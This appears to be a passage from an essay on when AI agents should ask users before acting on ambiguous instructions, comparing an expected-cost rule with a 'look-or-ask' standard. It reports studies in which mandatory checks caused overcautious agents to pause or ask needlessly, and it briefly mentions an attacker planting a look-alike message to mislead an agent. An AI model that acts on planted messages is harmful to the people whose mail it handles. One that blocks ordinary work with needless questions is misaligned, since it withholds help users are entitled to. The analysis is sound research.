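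The method did best when the penalty for asking was moderate and lost at the two highest penalties. At 0.20, an agent that never asked would have scored 0, so Gemini was losing more points by asking than it gained from the answers. It may have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where the stakes were ten times higher.

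In all four tasks the user left information out but never described the wrong thing, whereas the user who says "Sarah's email" does. The agent was also given a list of possible goals, but in either inbox it would have to add the unseen message to the list itself.

### A rule that ignores the odds

Zhao and colleagues take a different approach in their *look-or-ask standard*. For each claim that an instruction takes for granted or that the user states, at least one of three things must hold before the user loses the chance to object:

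- *Settled*: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- *Resolved*: the user has answered an open question about the claim in a way that permits the action.
- *Disclosed*: the agent told the user about the claim while the user could still undo the action.

If any claim fails all three tests, the agent is not allowed to act. The definition does not weigh probabilities or consequences, so it requires the agent to look or ask "whatever the chance of a collision", meaning a second record that also fits. Zhao and colleagues contrast the definition with the work of Howard, Horvitz and Dong for this reason.

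In inbox B, the agent must not tell Sarah Lee that Thursday is fine, because her invoice shows that she didn't propose Thursday. It also must not send the reply to Priya on its own authority, because the claim that someone named Sarah proposed Thursday is still unsupported. It can ask or leave a draft with a note. The expected-cost rule leads to the same choice with p at 0.80.

The expected-cost rule and the look-or-ask standard give different answers when the agent is nearly certain. Suppose the agent in inbox A has searched every folder and account, and this user has twice before written "Sarah" and meant Priya. The agent might put p at 0.99, leaving 1% for the possibility that the user means a conversation that never reached the mailbox. With L = 60 and a fully reliable question, the expected cost is 0.6 for sending and 1 for asking, so under the expected-cost rule the agent should send.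 Under the look-or-ask standard it should still ask, because no Sarah has written and the user doesn't know that. If the mail program can hold the reply for long enough, the agent may instead schedule it and tell the user at once.

### Whether the odds should count

One argument for ignoring the odds is that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. An agent that is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time will send the reply expecting to lose 0.6 minutes on average. It will actually lose an average of 6 minutes, while asking would take 1. These errors don't cancel out, even if the agent overestimates p as often as it underestimates it. The agent acts without asking only when its estimate is high, and high estimates include a disproportionate share of the overestimates. An attacker can also raise p by planting a message that fits the description, but that doesn't establish what the user meant.

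The fixed rule also protects people outside the conversation. When the agent skips a question, the user saves a minute, but the namesake in Zhao and colleagues' retail test loses an order. L should include the namesake's loss, but the developer sets L and the namesake has no say in it. Under the look-or-ask standard, the namesake's protection doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how much the order mattered.

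The standard can also require a very large number of questions. If a lookup returns only the first match, the agent can never see whether a second record exists, so under the standard it must ask every time. Suppose one customer in 1,000 shares a name and zip code with another, and the lookup returns the wrong one in half of those cases. An agent that trusts the lookup is then wrong once in 2,000 conversations, so the standard requires 2,000 questions to prevent one error. Under the expected-cost rule, the agent would ask only if the error were at least 2,000 times as bad as a question, which is equivalent to more than 33 hours if each question takes a minute.

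Fixing the lookup, as Zhao and colleagues propose, is better where possible, but the agent's user usually can't do that and has to answer the questions in the meantime. Those questions also add to approval fatigue, which raises e in the expected-cost rule for every later question.

It is also unclear where the list of claims ends. "Reply to Sarah's email" assumes that someone named Sarah sent an email. Arguably it also assumes that nobody has broken into her account, that she still wants an answer, and that she hasn't already cancelled the meeting by phone. An agent that had to check all of these would never send anything. The developer who writes the list has to decide which claims are worth checking, and will probably choose those that are likely to be false or would do harm if they were. That choice still depends on probabilities, although the agent doesn't have to estimate them for each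 email.

A developer can combine the two by using rough estimates of harm and error to decide which actions and claims need a check, then having the agent carry out that check every time. For example, the agent would always ask before deleting something, even if it has reasoned that asking is unnecessary, but could write a draft without asking.

### What a compulsory check costs

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested a check of this kind, which runs after the agent chooses a tool and before it uses it. The agent scores the candidates for each target from 0 to 1 and may go ahead only if the best score is above a minimum and beats the second-best by a set margin. A stricter version also makes the agent record its evidence for the choice. In the experiment, both versions were prompt instructions and used no separately calibrated scores.

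Across 60 tasks and five models, agents without a check acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents with either version of the check never acted on the wrong target, but the share of tasks they completed correctly fell from about 74% to 31.7% with the simpler version and 26.0% with the stricter one.

In every 100 runs, the simpler check prevented about 26 wrong actions and held the agent back 68 times. If a user could have answered a question correctly each time the agent was held back, the expected-cost rule would favor the check whenever a wrong action was more than about 2.6 times as bad as asking a question. By that measure, the check is easily worth running before the agent sends an email, but not before it writes a draft.

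Only 5 of the 60 tasks could not be settled without the user, so most of those 68 pauses came on tasks the agent could have settled without asking. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only when the task had a single plausible candidate. The comparison is also biased toward the check, because the agents without it had to act and weren't allowed to ask.

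The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Agents without a check were wrong in at least 90% of runs when the right target depended on a date or when the records didn't contain enough information to identify it. They made no mistakes with document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records, so pausing to check could not reduce errors there. A developer with figures like these could require the check for calendar events and drop it for some other kinds of record.

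A wrong target can also carry through a longer task. If an agent finds the wrong account, it may then log a note on it, change its renewal date and email its owner. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested eight models on tasks like this, with a wrong target planted at the start. The table shows totals over 1,280 runs per method.

| Method | Wrong actions | Unneeded questions | Tasks completed |
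|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Keep the first target throughout | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| A second model rereads the instruction | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

When no errors were planted, agents that had started with the correct target later switched to a wrong one in 18% of tasks. Making agents keep their first target eliminated these switches. When the first target was wrong, however, this safeguard made agents repeat the mistake at every step and tripled the number of wrong actions.

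Having a small, cheap model reread the instruction cut wrong actions by 79% but added about 1,300 unneeded questions, a little under two for each wrong action prevented. The ratio would be worse in ordinary use, because most tasks don't begin with a planted error and the check would have fewer wrong actions to prevent.

Neither safeguard is designed to handle a mistaken description. In inbox B, a check that scores candidates by name would pass Sarah Lee's invoice, and a second model that rereads the instruction and searches for "Sarah's email" would find the same invoice. If the user has since said "I meant Priya's", a checker given only the original instruction could undo the correction, so it also needs the user's later messages.

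### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Accepting Thursday in a reply to Sarah Lee's invoice would be too literal. Sending the reply to Priya when p was still 0.33, before the agent knew about her job, would be too liberal. This guidance gives no threshold for how sure the agent must be before it corrects a name.

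In the constitution, Anthropic generally prefers giving Claude good judgment to giving it fixed rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It thinks rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. By those criteria, an agent can use its judgment about a draft in either inbox. A fixed check makes more sense for "Delete Sarah's email", which can destroy the only copy of something, and for "Send Sarah the contract", which a stranger can exploit. Anthropic also says it doesn't want "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, which counts against asking about every small doubt.

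The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a comparable document, discusses the risk that an assistant misunderstands its task (OpenAI, 2025). It tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to value-of-information reasoning, because it focuses on assumptions that would change the action. In both inboxes, the agent should ask before sending the acceptance, because that step depends entirely on which message the user meant.

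OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions leave things out, an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The draft in inbox A fits that guidance. An agent told to "accept the meeting" fills in a missing detail when it works out who the sender is, but if the user says "Sarah's email" and the agent writes to Priya, it overrides what the user said. The permission to fill in details doesn't clearly cover that, so the agent has a reason to tell the user about the change even if it only writes a draft.

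Published rules also don't show how models behave. OpenAI has tested how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. But those tests covered text conversations and had not yet been extended to agents, so they don't measure how often a model with mailbox access asks before emailing the wrong person.
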